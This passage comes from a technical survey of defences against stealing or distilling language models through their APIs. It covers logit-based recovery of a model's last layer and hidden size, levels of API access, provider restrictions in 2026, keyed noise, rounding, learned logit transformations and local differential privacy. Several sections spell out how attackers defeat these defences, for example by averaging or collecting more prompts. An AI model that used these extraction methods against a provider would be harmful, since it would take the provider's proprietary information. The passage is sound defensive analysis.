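For ada and babbage, the typical error in a recovered weight was below 0.0007 after allowing for the unknown $G$. In the tests on open models, the typical error for a matrix of random starting weights was about 0.02. The team later deleted the data recovered from ada and babbage.

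Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the true hidden size at 4,096 because hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two and about 500 corrupted lists would account for the excess. Since most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token.

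That estimate is much less certain than the measurements in the table. Babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, so OpenAI has not always used powers of two. A size inside the measured range, such as 4,608, would fit the measurements without assuming that any lists were corrupted. The guess about the number of parameters depends on the guess about width, and the whole model could be far larger if it uses only some of its parts for each token.

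Neither team came close to copying a model. Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone can't determine $W$ exactly in a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all these models. They also saw no obvious way to extract the layers before the last one, because those layers are not linear. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, which could in principle distinguish the true matrix from the other candidates, but finding it is computationally hard in general. A competitor gains only the last layer and the model's width, which is a clue to its total size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, though they thought the layer might help with other attacks.

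Finlayson and colleagues went further and argued that providers should not change their interfaces. The subspace that a model's outputs occupy works as a signature, so outsiders can use it to audit the provider. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model against the terms of its licence, unless the company had first retrained the model slightly. These benefits make the argument persuasive when only the last layer is at stake, but it is weaker on distillation. Finlayson and colleagues dismissed the effect of cheaper full outputs on copying because copying was already a known threat, but a provider trying to make copying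 harder still has a reason to keep full outputs expensive.

Providers did not take the advice. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the response. That combination had let them collect the probabilities of prompt tokens in bulk. The later changes by OpenAI and Google blocked the new method or made it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the high cost of working without probabilities. They warned that this cost would fall, because someone who has mapped a model's subspace can share the map, and about 4,096 values then determine the other 96,000 in any new list.

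### Six levels of access

The options below run from the most open to the strictest. All of them leave the text itself unchanged.

| What the provider returns | Recovering the last layer | Distilling from probabilities | Distilling from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logits | Possible | Possible in full | Possible |
| Top 20 log probabilities, with logit bias | Possible at a higher cost | Possible in part | Possible |
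| Rounded probabilities, with logit bias | Harder, depending on the rounding | Less effective | Possible |
| Probabilities or logit bias, but never both in one request | About ten times as expensive | Possible in part | Possible |
| Probability of the chosen token only, without logit bias | Blocked | Very little to learn from | Possible |
| Text only, without logit bias | Blocked | Impractical | Possible |

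**Full logits** suit researchers who work on their own or open models.

**The top few probabilities** give honest customers most of what they need, but also give a copier much of what it wants. In the restaurant example, three tokens account for 99% of the probability. A longer list can also reveal information about the prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studied models answering yes-or-no questions about images. The top two logits carried information about noise in the image, which legitimately affects the answer. Larger sets also carried details irrelevant to the question. A business that stores or shares these larger sets could therefore expose something private about a customer's picture, even though two values are enough for a yes-or-no question.

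**Rounding** works better on probabilities than on their logarithms. Rounded to whole percentages, the restaurant labels become 98%, 1% and 0%. The customer can still apply a 95% threshold, but a copier can no longer tell that "Positive" was about twice as likely as "Negative". Log probabilities rounded to one decimal place, −4.8 and −5.6, would preserve that comparison. Rounding gives little protection if customers can still use logit bias, because they can raise an unlikely token's probability until it survives rounding. Adding random noise is a separate defence with its own drawbacks.

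If a provider offers logit bias and token probabilities separately but not together, each customer can still use whichever one they need. Carlini and colleagues found that their extraction method cost about ten times as much with logit bias alone as with both. At that rate, extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost roughly $20,000 instead of $2,000, which would deter a student but not a rival company. The restriction doesn't protect against distillation from probabilities, which doesn't require logit bias.

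**Returning only the chosen token's probability** still gives customers a simple confidence score. A student model could learn that the teacher was 97.9% sure of "Neutral", but not how it divided the other 2.1%. The provider also has to remove logit bias, because Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits, though less precisely, in a test that showed only the top token's probability and allowed score adjustments of a single fixed amount.

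**Text alone** is the strictest option, but again only if the provider also removes logit bias. Both teams describe ways to reconstruct logits just from how logit bias changes the model's choice of token. Without logit bias or returned probabilities, a copier can still estimate probabilities by repeating a prompt. A thousand requests for the restaurant label would return "Positive" about eight times and "Negative" about four. These counts give a rough estimate for one token position in one answer, and most of the 100,000 possible tokens would never appear. Distillation from probabilities needs such estimates for millions of positions, so when each one takes this many requests, it makes more sense to train on the text.

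A provider could also change the model instead of the interface. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768 by widening its last layer with small random contributions that barely affected its predictions. This hides the true width but does nothing to prevent distillation. Finlayson and colleagues point to designs whose outputs don't fall in a small subspace, but using one would require training a new model.

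### What providers return in 2026

The strongest commercial models now mostly return text alone. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide that predates GPT-6.2, tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities whenever a model's reasoning is on. Customers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models return no log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still return them when customers switch reasoning off.

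Developers have found log probability support unreliable even where it should work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another OpenAI forum thread, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All of them returned the chosen token's log probability, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on most. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud lists logit bias among the settings that GPT-5-generation reasoning models do not support.

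Google has also stopped returning log probabilities from some newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why two newer models returned no log probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. According to the reply, this is intended, and the 3.X models no longer return them. Google Cloud's API reference still defines the fields, so a developer who reads only the reference could plan a product around data that these models don't return. Google's newer Interactions API omits the fields altogether. According to the reply to LossFunctionary's post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google simplified that interface to return a single best answer.

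Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API run on Claude. The layer ignores requests for log probabilities and logit bias without returning an error, so a program that uses logit bias to ban a word would keep running, but the word could appear. Anthropic directs developers who need a fixed format to the structured outputs in its own API, but names no substitute for the probabilities.

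Anthropic has also restricted the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. Its *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of the same documentation, states that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 and any non-default value of top-p, a setting that limits the choice to the most probable tokens. In its guide, OpenAI likewise tells developers to remove both settings when reasoning is on. Carlini and colleagues had warned that free control over temperature might be another way to learn about logits. None of this documentation gives copying as the reason for the restrictions, so simpler interfaces and the way reasoning models work may explain them as much as security does.

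### Choosing a setting

A provider that wants to protect only its last layer can remove logit bias and still return a short list of probabilities, since 20 values that the customer didn't choose reveal almost nothing about $W$. Customers would keep their confidence scores, and structured output and a block-list would cover many uses of logit bias.

A provider that worries about distillation should also stop returning alternative tokens and their probabilities. If customers depend on confidence scores, it can return the chosen token's probability, rounded to a whole percentage, or offer the full list only on small models that are less worth copying. It should return an error when a program requests a removed field, so that developers notice the change before their users do.

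Removing token probabilities and logit bias from an API blocks the direct method of extracting the model's last layer and makes distillation from probabilities impractical, but attackers can still train on the text the model generates.

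## Adding noise to token probabilities

Some providers can't remove token probabilities because their customers depend on them for confidence scores, but they can still alter the numbers. They can add new random noise to every response, add noise determined by the prompt and a secret key, round the numbers, or pass them through a transformation trained to hinder student models.

The provider also has to decide where to add the noise. If it changes only the probabilities it returns, the model writes the same text. If it changes the logits before the model picks a token, the text changes too, and customers who never asked for probabilities may get worse answers.

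### Averaging out fresh noise

Suppose a provider adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to every logit, and draws new numbers for each response. In the restaurant example, the log probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" differ by 0.81. The noise typically shifts that difference by 1.4, so the two labels are in the wrong order in about 28% of responses.

A copier can send the same prompt $n$ times and average the results. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has noise of only

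$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging over 100 repeats shrinks the noise in each score from 1 to 0.1, and the noise in the difference to 0.14, so the copier can measure the gap of 0.81 quite well. But a customer who sends only one request gets the full noise. If a message has only two possible labels and the model is 97.9% sure of one, this noise would push the reported figure below a 95% threshold about a quarter of the time, and the company would send the message to its staff unnecessarily.

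Ordinary rounding gives the same result every time, so repeating a prompt doesn't help an attacker recover the original probability. Probabilities of 0.8% and 1.2% both come back as 1%. But randomised rounding would turn 0.8% into 1% in 80% of responses and into 0% in the rest, so the average over many responses would reveal the original value.

A copier with a limited budget who repeats prompts can afford fewer different ones. *CREDIT* (2026), a paper on proving ownership of copied neural networks, tested this trade-off by fixing the total number of requests and increasing the share used for repeats. The copy's accuracy fell rapidly because it was trained on fewer different inputs. The paper treats this as evidence that noise withstands averaging, but a copier who is distilling a model doesn't need repeats, because training itself averages out the noise.

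To see why, write $\hat p(v)$ for the noisy probability of token $v$. Averaged over the noise, the student's penalty is

$$-\sum_v \mathbb{E}[\hat p(v)]\,\ln p_S(v),$$

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the mean of the noisy ones. If 100 different restaurant reviews deserve about the same probabilities, a student that treats them alike learns from 100 separate draws of the noise, and most of it cancels.

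A small bias remains, because noise in the logits doesn't cancel exactly once softmax has turned them into probabilities. In the two-label example, the mean is about 95% instead of 97.9%. A copier who knows the noise level can correct for this. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) also proposes averaging and variance-weighting to correct for teachers whose outputs vary by chance, and proves both optimal for linear models.

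### Noise fixed by a secret key

A provider can return the same noise whenever it receives the same prompt, so that attackers can't remove the noise simply by repeating the prompt. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on GPT-2, ada and babbage. More noise made the recovered last layer less accurate but also made the outputs less useful. The researchers also tested whether the small errors from storing weights at lower precision would protect a model on their own, but the attack found the hidden size of Llama-7B with the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

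Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, turned fixed noise into a full design. Its purpose is to hide the size of the hidden state, which an attacker can otherwise find by counting independent lists of logits. The provider feeds the hidden state $g(x)$ into a keyed hash, and uses the result as the seed for the noise:

$$s = \mathrm{PRF}_k(g(x)), \qquad \tilde z = z + \varepsilon(s)$$

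A pseudorandom function (PRF) always gives the same output for the same secret key $k$ and input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key.

The noise must differ between prompts, because an attacker could remove fixed noise by subtracting one response from all the others. Seeding the noise from the last few tokens, as some watermarks do, would not prevent this, because the attacker could end every prompt with the same words.

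Generating the noise from a hash of the hidden state is unreliable if calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run, as they can, because a hash changes completely when one digit of its input changes. Unless the provider makes the calculations exactly reproducible, the noise can change each time the same prompt is sent. Boyle and colleagues mention hashing the full prompt instead. This avoids the problem, but an attacker can add a space to the prompt and get new noise on nearly the same probabilities.

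The main experiment used Mistral-7B, an open model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The researchers collected logits for 10,000 prompts, each made of two random tokens, and added a constant to a random half of each prompt's logits. With a constant of 0.1, the singular values still dropped sharply at position 4,096. At 0.5, the curve of singular values still bent there, but at 1 or 2 it no longer revealed the hidden size.

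They then tried averaging, with the constant set to 2, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 1. Fresh noise stopped protecting the model at around 40 repeats, when averaging had reduced its standard deviation to about 0.16. This fits the first experiment, where noise of 0.05 failed and noise of 0.25 left a visible bend. With 40 repeats, finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $8,000 instead of $200.

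Keyed noise survived averaging over 50 sets of logits, but the test was easier to pass. Each set came from different random prompts, and averaging unrelated prompts blurs the model's own signal along with the noise. Boyle and colleagues suspect this explains the difference. The experiment did not test an attacker who sends 50 slight variations of each prompt, which would preserve more of the signal.

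An attacker can also collect more prompts. If the noise is independent between prompts and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the covariance of the logits (how they vary together) is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde z) = W\,\mathrm{Cov}(g)\,W^{\top} + \sigma^2 I$$

The noise adds the same amount in every direction, while the model's signal adds extra in only 4,096 of them, so those directions should stand out again with enough prompts. The experiment used ten thousand prompts, fewer than the number of tokens in Mistral's vocabulary, so it is weak evidence about an attacker with hundreds of thousands. Boyle and colleagues themselves warn that more sophisticated averaging might defeat additive noise.

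They therefore prefer a second design, which applies the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})$, to the logits, using a random $\alpha$ between 1 and 4 for each prompt, and then adds keyed noise. Softplus alone gives no protection, because an attacker can invert it. When the noise was a constant, a tailored attack still estimated the hidden size at about 3,600. Every attack they tried failed when they added Gaussian (normally distributed) noise to a quarter of the logits.

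The table shows the loss of quality. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower is better. The fourth column gives the average share of probability that moved to different tokens.

| Change to Mistral-7B's logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved | Hides the hidden size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 3.40 | 0% | No |
| Constant of 1 on 25% of logits | 54.61 | 3.73 | 18% | Yes |
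| Constant of 2 on 50% | 49.28 | 4.49 | 34% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on 25% | 55.28 | 3.58 | 14% | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.78 | 3.26 | 48% | No |
| Softplus and Gaussian noise on 25% | 56.55 | 3.37 | 50% | Yes |

The preferred design lowers the MMLU score by only 1.2 points, because the most likely tokens mostly keep their order. But half of the probability ends up on the wrong tokens, which would make the probabilities useless as confidence scores. The perplexity test is also lenient, because it used text generated at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Text sampled at ordinary settings would probably suffer much more. Even simple Gaussian noise did more harm to a small model. Adding it to a quarter of GPT-2's logits raised perplexity from 19.3 to 31.6.

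Cryptography supports the claim that outsiders can't predict the noise. Experiments show that the noise conceals the model's hidden size, but they cover only the attacks in the paper. A provider that can remove logit bias gets the same protection more easily, so this design is mainly of interest to providers that have to return full logits.

Keyed noise protects even less against distillation. The student model doesn't have the key, so the noise on different prompts is effectively independent and cancels out during training, just as fresh noise does.

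### Keeping the top token unchanged

In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. If a defence changes the logits but never changes which one is highest, the model picks the same first token, then the same second token after it, and so on to the end. The whole answer is identical, so the defence doesn't affect a copier who trains on greedy text.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, built such a defence for image classifiers, which choose one label for a picture instead of writing text. They adapted antidistillation sampling, which adds $\lambda\hat\Delta$ to the scores to harm a student. For each picture they calculate the largest strength $\lambda$ that keeps the top label $t$ ahead of every rival $j$:

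$$\lambda\,(\hat\Delta_j - \hat\Delta_t) < z_t - z_j$$

If the top label leads a rival by 2, and the defence at strength 1 would shift the gap by 4 in the rival's favour, the strength must stay below 0.5 to keep the top label ahead.

Students trained on the altered probabilities lost 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, three standard image tests, while the teacher lost none. Without the limit on the defence's strength, harming students as much would have lowered the teacher's accuracy by 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points respectively.

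However, a copier can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. On the two CIFAR tests, students trained on labels scored 17.1 and 29.7 points higher than those trained on the altered probabilities, so switching to labels recovers almost all of the losses above. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the defence removes only the advantage of probabilities over labels, and in these tests that advantage was close to zero.

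They report that customers lose nothing, but they measure only whether the top label is correct. Customers who need only that label don't need the probabilities, so the provider could withhold them. Customers who do need the probabilities get deliberately distorted ones.

Language models usually sample their text at random instead of decoding greedily. If the provider leaves the sampling unchanged, copiers can still train on the text or estimate the probabilities from repeated requests. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who sends such requests through several accounts. Li and colleagues say they designed DOGe to change the text itself because copying a model from its text is easy.

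### Lower bounds on a student's error

Two papers from workshops at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, set limits on how well any student can learn from perturbed outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* assumes a student that approximates its teacher from a finite number of randomly perturbed responses. It gives a lower bound on the student's error that depends on the size of the perturbation and the number of queries. For certain perturbations, the error stays above a constant as long as the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

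A permanent limit of this kind can arise when two possible teachers that differ by an amount $d$ produce the same perturbed outputs. The student can't tell which one it is copying, so by a standard argument its estimate must be wrong by at least $d/2$ for one of them. Rounding to the nearest percentage point has this effect. A teacher that gives a token 0.8% and one that gives it 1.2% both return 1%, so the student's estimate is off by at least 0.2 percentage points for one of them, however many queries it makes.

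Adding fresh Gaussian noise to each response does not permanently limit what a student can learn about the teacher. With $n$ responses, a student can distinguish teachers whose logits differ by roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The student can recover the hidden information by collecting more responses unless the perturbation destroys it, as rounding does.

*Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* changes the logits based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. For a student trained on the altered outputs, it gives a lower bound on the distillation loss, the penalty that remains after training. This bound grows at least with the square of the strength of the changes. The students' losses in the paper's experiments were above the bound, but that would be true of any valid lower bound, even one too low to matter.

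The paper describes its models as provably un-distillable. That is too strong, since a student with some unavoidable loss can still be useful. Honest customers also pay at a similar rate. If a provider multiplies each probability $p(v)$ by $e^{\lambda u(v)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one, then for small $\lambda$ the KL divergence between the original and the altered probabilities is

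$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u)$$

The error in the customer's numbers therefore also grows with the square of the strength.

Neither bound protects text that the model samples from its original probabilities. They can apply to a student trained on text only if the provider perturbs the probabilities before sampling. Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, analysed a student that sees only sampled labels. With $|S|$ possible inputs, $|A|$ labels and $n$ samples, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

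$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|}{n}}$$

With 1,000 inputs and 10 labels, the formula gives 0.1 for a million samples and 0.01 for 100 million. A language model has far too many possible prompts for the formula to predict how many samples a copier would need in practice. It does show that returning only sampled outputs does not permanently limit what a copier can learn, and that returning probabilities mainly lets the copier learn faster.

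### A learned transformation

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* takes a different approach, and trains a transformation to remove what a student would learn from the logits beyond the correct token. The paper measures this with conditional mutual information. If $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ the correct next token and $Z$ the teacher's logits, the quantity is

$$I(X;Z \mid Y) = H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Z, Y),$$

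where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$. Take four equally likely reviews whose correct label is "Neutral". If each produces different logits, someone who knows the label can use them to identify the review, so they carry two bits of information. If the logits fall into two identical pairs, they carry one bit, and if all four are the same they carry none. In the last case the student learns no more than it would from the label.

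The defence multiplies the logits by a matrix $M$. The paper proves that this can never increase the conditional mutual information, whatever matrix the provider chooses. But if the matrix is invertible, the information stays exactly the same, because a copier who knew the matrix could undo it. The paper's matrix has the form

$$M = I + AB,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with 32 columns and 32 rows. For a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes 6.4 million numbers instead of 10 billion. A matrix of this form is nearly always invertible. The theorem therefore guarantees little, and the protection has to come from how the provider trains $A$ and $B$.

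That training has two goals. The first is to keep the correct token likely. The second is to make the altered logits change a stand-in student's weights in a different direction from the original logits. In one run, the angle between the two directions grew from zero to about 102 degrees, so training on the altered logits would have moved the student slightly against the original direction. The paper acknowledges that it has no proof linking the second goal to the information measure, and it gives no bound on the student's error.

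In the experiments, the teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the students were smaller models from the same families, because comparing logits token by token requires a shared vocabulary. The students trained half on correct answers from the datasets and half on the teacher's logits. The scores below are for the classic form of distillation.

| Test and student | Correct answers only | With original logits | With altered logits |
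|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.9 | 46.3 | 42.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4 | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8 | 33.2 | 29.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.8 | 23.4 | 18.4 |

Every student did worse with the altered logits than with the originals. On MATH-500, the teacher's own score fell from 53.8 to 50.4.

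A copier who notices the harm can ignore the logits, so the defence cannot push that copier's score below the one in the first column. For the three students on MATH-500, it can therefore remove at most 1.4 to 2.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance on 500 questions. The Llama students gained nothing from the original logits, so the defence had nothing to remove. The original logits helped Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K the most, adding 4.7 points, and the defence removed only about 30% of that gain.

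The stand-in students used to train the matrix were also harmed more, losing an average of 8.8 points on GSM8K across four distillation methods, compared with 4.5 for the other students. None of the four methods involves trying to undo the matrix. Savani and colleagues warn that a copier who saves enough inputs and outputs can learn to reverse fixed changes to logits. The paper also has no test of a student trained only on the defended teacher's text.

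### Setting the noise

For most providers that have to return probabilities, rounding to whole percentages is the best of these options, because the error is never more than half a percentage point and repeating a prompt doesn't reduce it. Rounding works better for a company that labels messages than for a researcher who studies rare outputs, because the probabilities of rare outputs mostly round to zero.

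A provider that still wants noise should add it only to the returned probabilities and fix it with a key, so that a copier gains nothing by repeating a prompt. It should also publish the size of the noise, because customers need it to adjust their thresholds. Keeping the size secret offers little protection, since a copier can estimate it from a few hundred prompts. Before release, the provider can check on labelled examples that the altered probabilities are still calibrated.

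The provider can also add noise only to suspicious sessions. Savani and colleagues cite a 2025 defence that monitors how sensitive a user's queries are and starts altering the logits once that sensitivity crosses a threshold. Most customers still get accurate logits, but a copier who spreads requests over many accounts may never reach the threshold.

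## Applying local differential privacy to answers

Designers of the defences described so far mostly chose the amount of noise by trial and error. With local differential privacy, the noise is set according to a privacy budget, ε, which limits how much each randomised value can reveal about the true one. This limit is mathematically proven, so it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Whether it helps against distillation depends on what the provider treats as the true value.

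### The definition

Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016), in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let $M$ be a random procedure that takes a true value and releases an output. It is ε-locally differentially private if, for any two true values $x$ and $x'$ and any output $y$,

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

At ε = 0, each output has the same probability whatever the true value is, so the output reveals nothing about that value. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. An observer who starts with even odds between two true values can reach odds of at most $e^\varepsilon$ to 1 after seeing the output.

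Budgets add up over releases. If a provider releases $k$ values with a budget of ε each, the total is at most $k\varepsilon$. A second rule, which Gaikwad (2025), in *AlignDP*, restates, accepts a small probability δ that the limit fails, and in return often gives a lower total:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{tot}} \le \sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}\;\varepsilon + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

For 500 releases at ε = 0.1, with δ at one in a million, the advanced composition bound gives a total ε of about 17 instead of the 50 from simple addition. The bound helps only when ε per release is small. At ε = 10, its second term alone exceeds 100 million, while simple addition gives 5,000.

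### What the guarantee protects

The true value in the definition could be a user's prompt, a record in the training data, one answer, or the model's whole behaviour, meaning how its answers generally relate to prompts. A provider worried about distillation needs to protect the whole behaviour, because a copier can lose or misread any single answer and still train a good student.

Researchers developed local differential privacy to protect personal data rather than models. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) studies the case where people do not trust even the statistician collecting their data. Each person randomises their answer before handing it over, and the statistician works out the overall pattern from many noisy answers. Google used a system of this kind, RAPPOR, in Chrome to monitor how malware affected users' homepage settings. Apple,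 as quoted in *Geometrizing rates of convergence under local differential privacy constraints* (2018), described the technique as a way to learn about its user community without learning about individuals.

Official guidance describes the same purpose. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, presents differential privacy as a measure of the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. Near, Darais and colleagues write in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that a privacy-preserving analysis should reveal useful information about the population.

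When a provider applies local differential privacy to a model's answers, each answer corresponds to an individual and the model's behaviour corresponds to the population. The noise hides single answers, which a copier doesn't need, but anyone who collects enough answers can still learn the overall pattern.

### A yes-or-no classifier

The simplest mechanism is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. For a question with two possible answers, it returns the true one with probability

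$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

and the opposite one otherwise. Kairouz and colleagues prove that no other mechanism with the same budget gives better estimates when there are only two possible values.

Suppose a provider sells a spam filter that answers "yes" or "no" and sets ε = 1. Honest customers get the model's actual answer 73% of the time, so the filter is wrong about more than one message in four even if the model is perfect.

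If the provider draws fresh noise for every request, a copier can send the same message 25 times and take the majority answer. The probability that at least 13 of the 25 answers are true is

$$\sum_{j=13}^{25}\binom{25}{j}\,0.731^{\,j}\;0.269^{\,25-j} \approx 0.993$$

The theorem still holds, but the budget for that message is now 25. The factor $e^{25}$ is about 72 billion, which is too large to be a practical limit.

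As with keyed noise, the provider can prevent this by repeating its first noisy answer to a message, which keeps the budget for that message at 1. But an honest customer who received a wrong answer will then keep receiving it.

As with noisy probabilities, the noise still averages out when a student trains on many different messages, though the copier needs more of them. For a question with $k$ possible values, Kairouz and colleagues show that randomised response multiplies the number of samples needed to estimate how often each value occurs by about

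$$\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^2$$

With two possible values and ε = 1, a copier needs roughly 4.7 times as many labels, or about 47,000 noisy labels in place of 10,000 accurate ones. That is a real expense for the copier, but a customer who wants to know about one particular message can't make up for the noise by buying more labels.

### The boundary layer

In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) tried to keep answers accurate for most customers by adding noise only where it would hinder a copier most. Their boundary differentially private layer protects classifiers with two labels. Many attacks on such models search for the decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the label. The provider chooses a distance Δ, and the layer randomises the labels of inputs within that distance of the boundary.

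When a request repeats an earlier input, the layer returns the stored label. Otherwise it runs the model to get the true label. It then moves each attribute of the input up and down by Δ, one at a time, and runs the model on the altered inputs. If any of them gets a different label, the original input is close to the boundary, so the layer randomises the input's label, stores the result and returns it. An input with 113 attributes needs up to 226 extra runs of the model.

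The guarantee concerns pairs of inputs near the boundary. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be their true labels and $A(y_1)$ and $A(y_2)$ the labels that the layer returns. The layer must satisfy

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[y_1=y_2 \mid A(y_1),A(y_2)]}{\Pr[y_1\ne y_2 \mid A(y_1),A(y_2)]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

so the returned labels give only limited evidence on whether the true ones match. To achieve this, the layer keeps a true label with probability

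$$\frac12+\frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This ε differs from the one in the standard definition. At ε = 1, the layer keeps the true label 84% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary randomised response. The main experiments used ε = 0.01, at which the layer keeps the true label 53.5% of the time, so a customer whose input falls near the boundary gets an almost random label.

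Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on a dataset of poisonous and edible mushrooms and on census records labelled by whether a person earned over $50,000. For each, they protected a logistic regression (a simple linear model) and a small neural network, then measured how often the copy agreed with the original on inputs near the boundary. The layer lowered agreement by up to 12 percentage points. After 20,000 queries, more than 80% of the answers were still the true ones in three of the four cases. On one model, they also compared the layer with flipping labels everywhere. When both defences held overall agreement to the same level, the copy was 5 to 7 points more accurate near the boundary with labels flipped everywhere than with the layer.

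The width of the zone affected agreement more than the privacy budget ε did. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered agreement by up to 12 points. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4 points, even though this cuts the share of true labels in the zone from 78% to 54%.

Agreement between the copy and the original model stopped rising as the copier sent more queries, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the layer protects the boundary permanently. Their definition supports a weaker claim, because it covers only two answers at a time. If 1,100 different inputs in one part of the zone share a true label, and each answer is right 53.5% of the time, a majority vote over the answers is right about 99% of the time. The plateau shows that the tested attack had stopped improving, but a better attack might continue to improve with more queries.

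The layer also depends on its store of past answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, attacked the layer with repeated queries at ε = 1. The protection was strong at first but soon wore off, and the copies eventually agreed with the originals over 80% of the time, almost as often as without a defence. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) also describes an attack that defeats the layer when it has no store. Even with a store, a copier might change an attribute slightly so that the input no longer matches a stored one.

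Yan and colleagues proposed shrinking the privacy budget as a user learns more about the model. This held the copy's accuracy between 50% and 60%, hardly better than guessing between two labels, while the protected model's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings. They acknowledge that the method slows an attack but does not rule it out, and that it works less well on models with many inputs.

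A longer paper by Zheng's team, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, extends the layer to models with more than two labels. A variant makes the noise fade with distance from the boundary, which lowered the copy's agreement by a further 4 points for logistic regression. In one example, a copier used 15,000 queries to raise agreement from 90% to 97%, and the layer cancelled that gain by making about one answer in nine wrong. The team considers this worthwhile because those queries are expensive, but a customer who relies on each answer may disagree.

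The results were weaker for larger models. On two image classifiers, the layer lowered agreement by 1.5 points when the copier sent randomly chosen images. When the copier chose images near the boundary, agreement fell by 4 points for handwritten digits and 2.7 points for photographs of objects. The team notes that a defence for labels cannot stop an attack that uses probabilities.

### Randomising the tokens of an answer

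A language model works like a classifier that chooses among tens of thousands of labels at every step. The boundary layer does not carry over easily, because a prompt has no numerical attributes to move up and down by Δ. Randomised response does carry over, and Zheng and colleagues suggest its many-valued form as a better basis for models with many labels. With $k$ possible tokens, the mechanism keeps the true one with probability

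$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}$$

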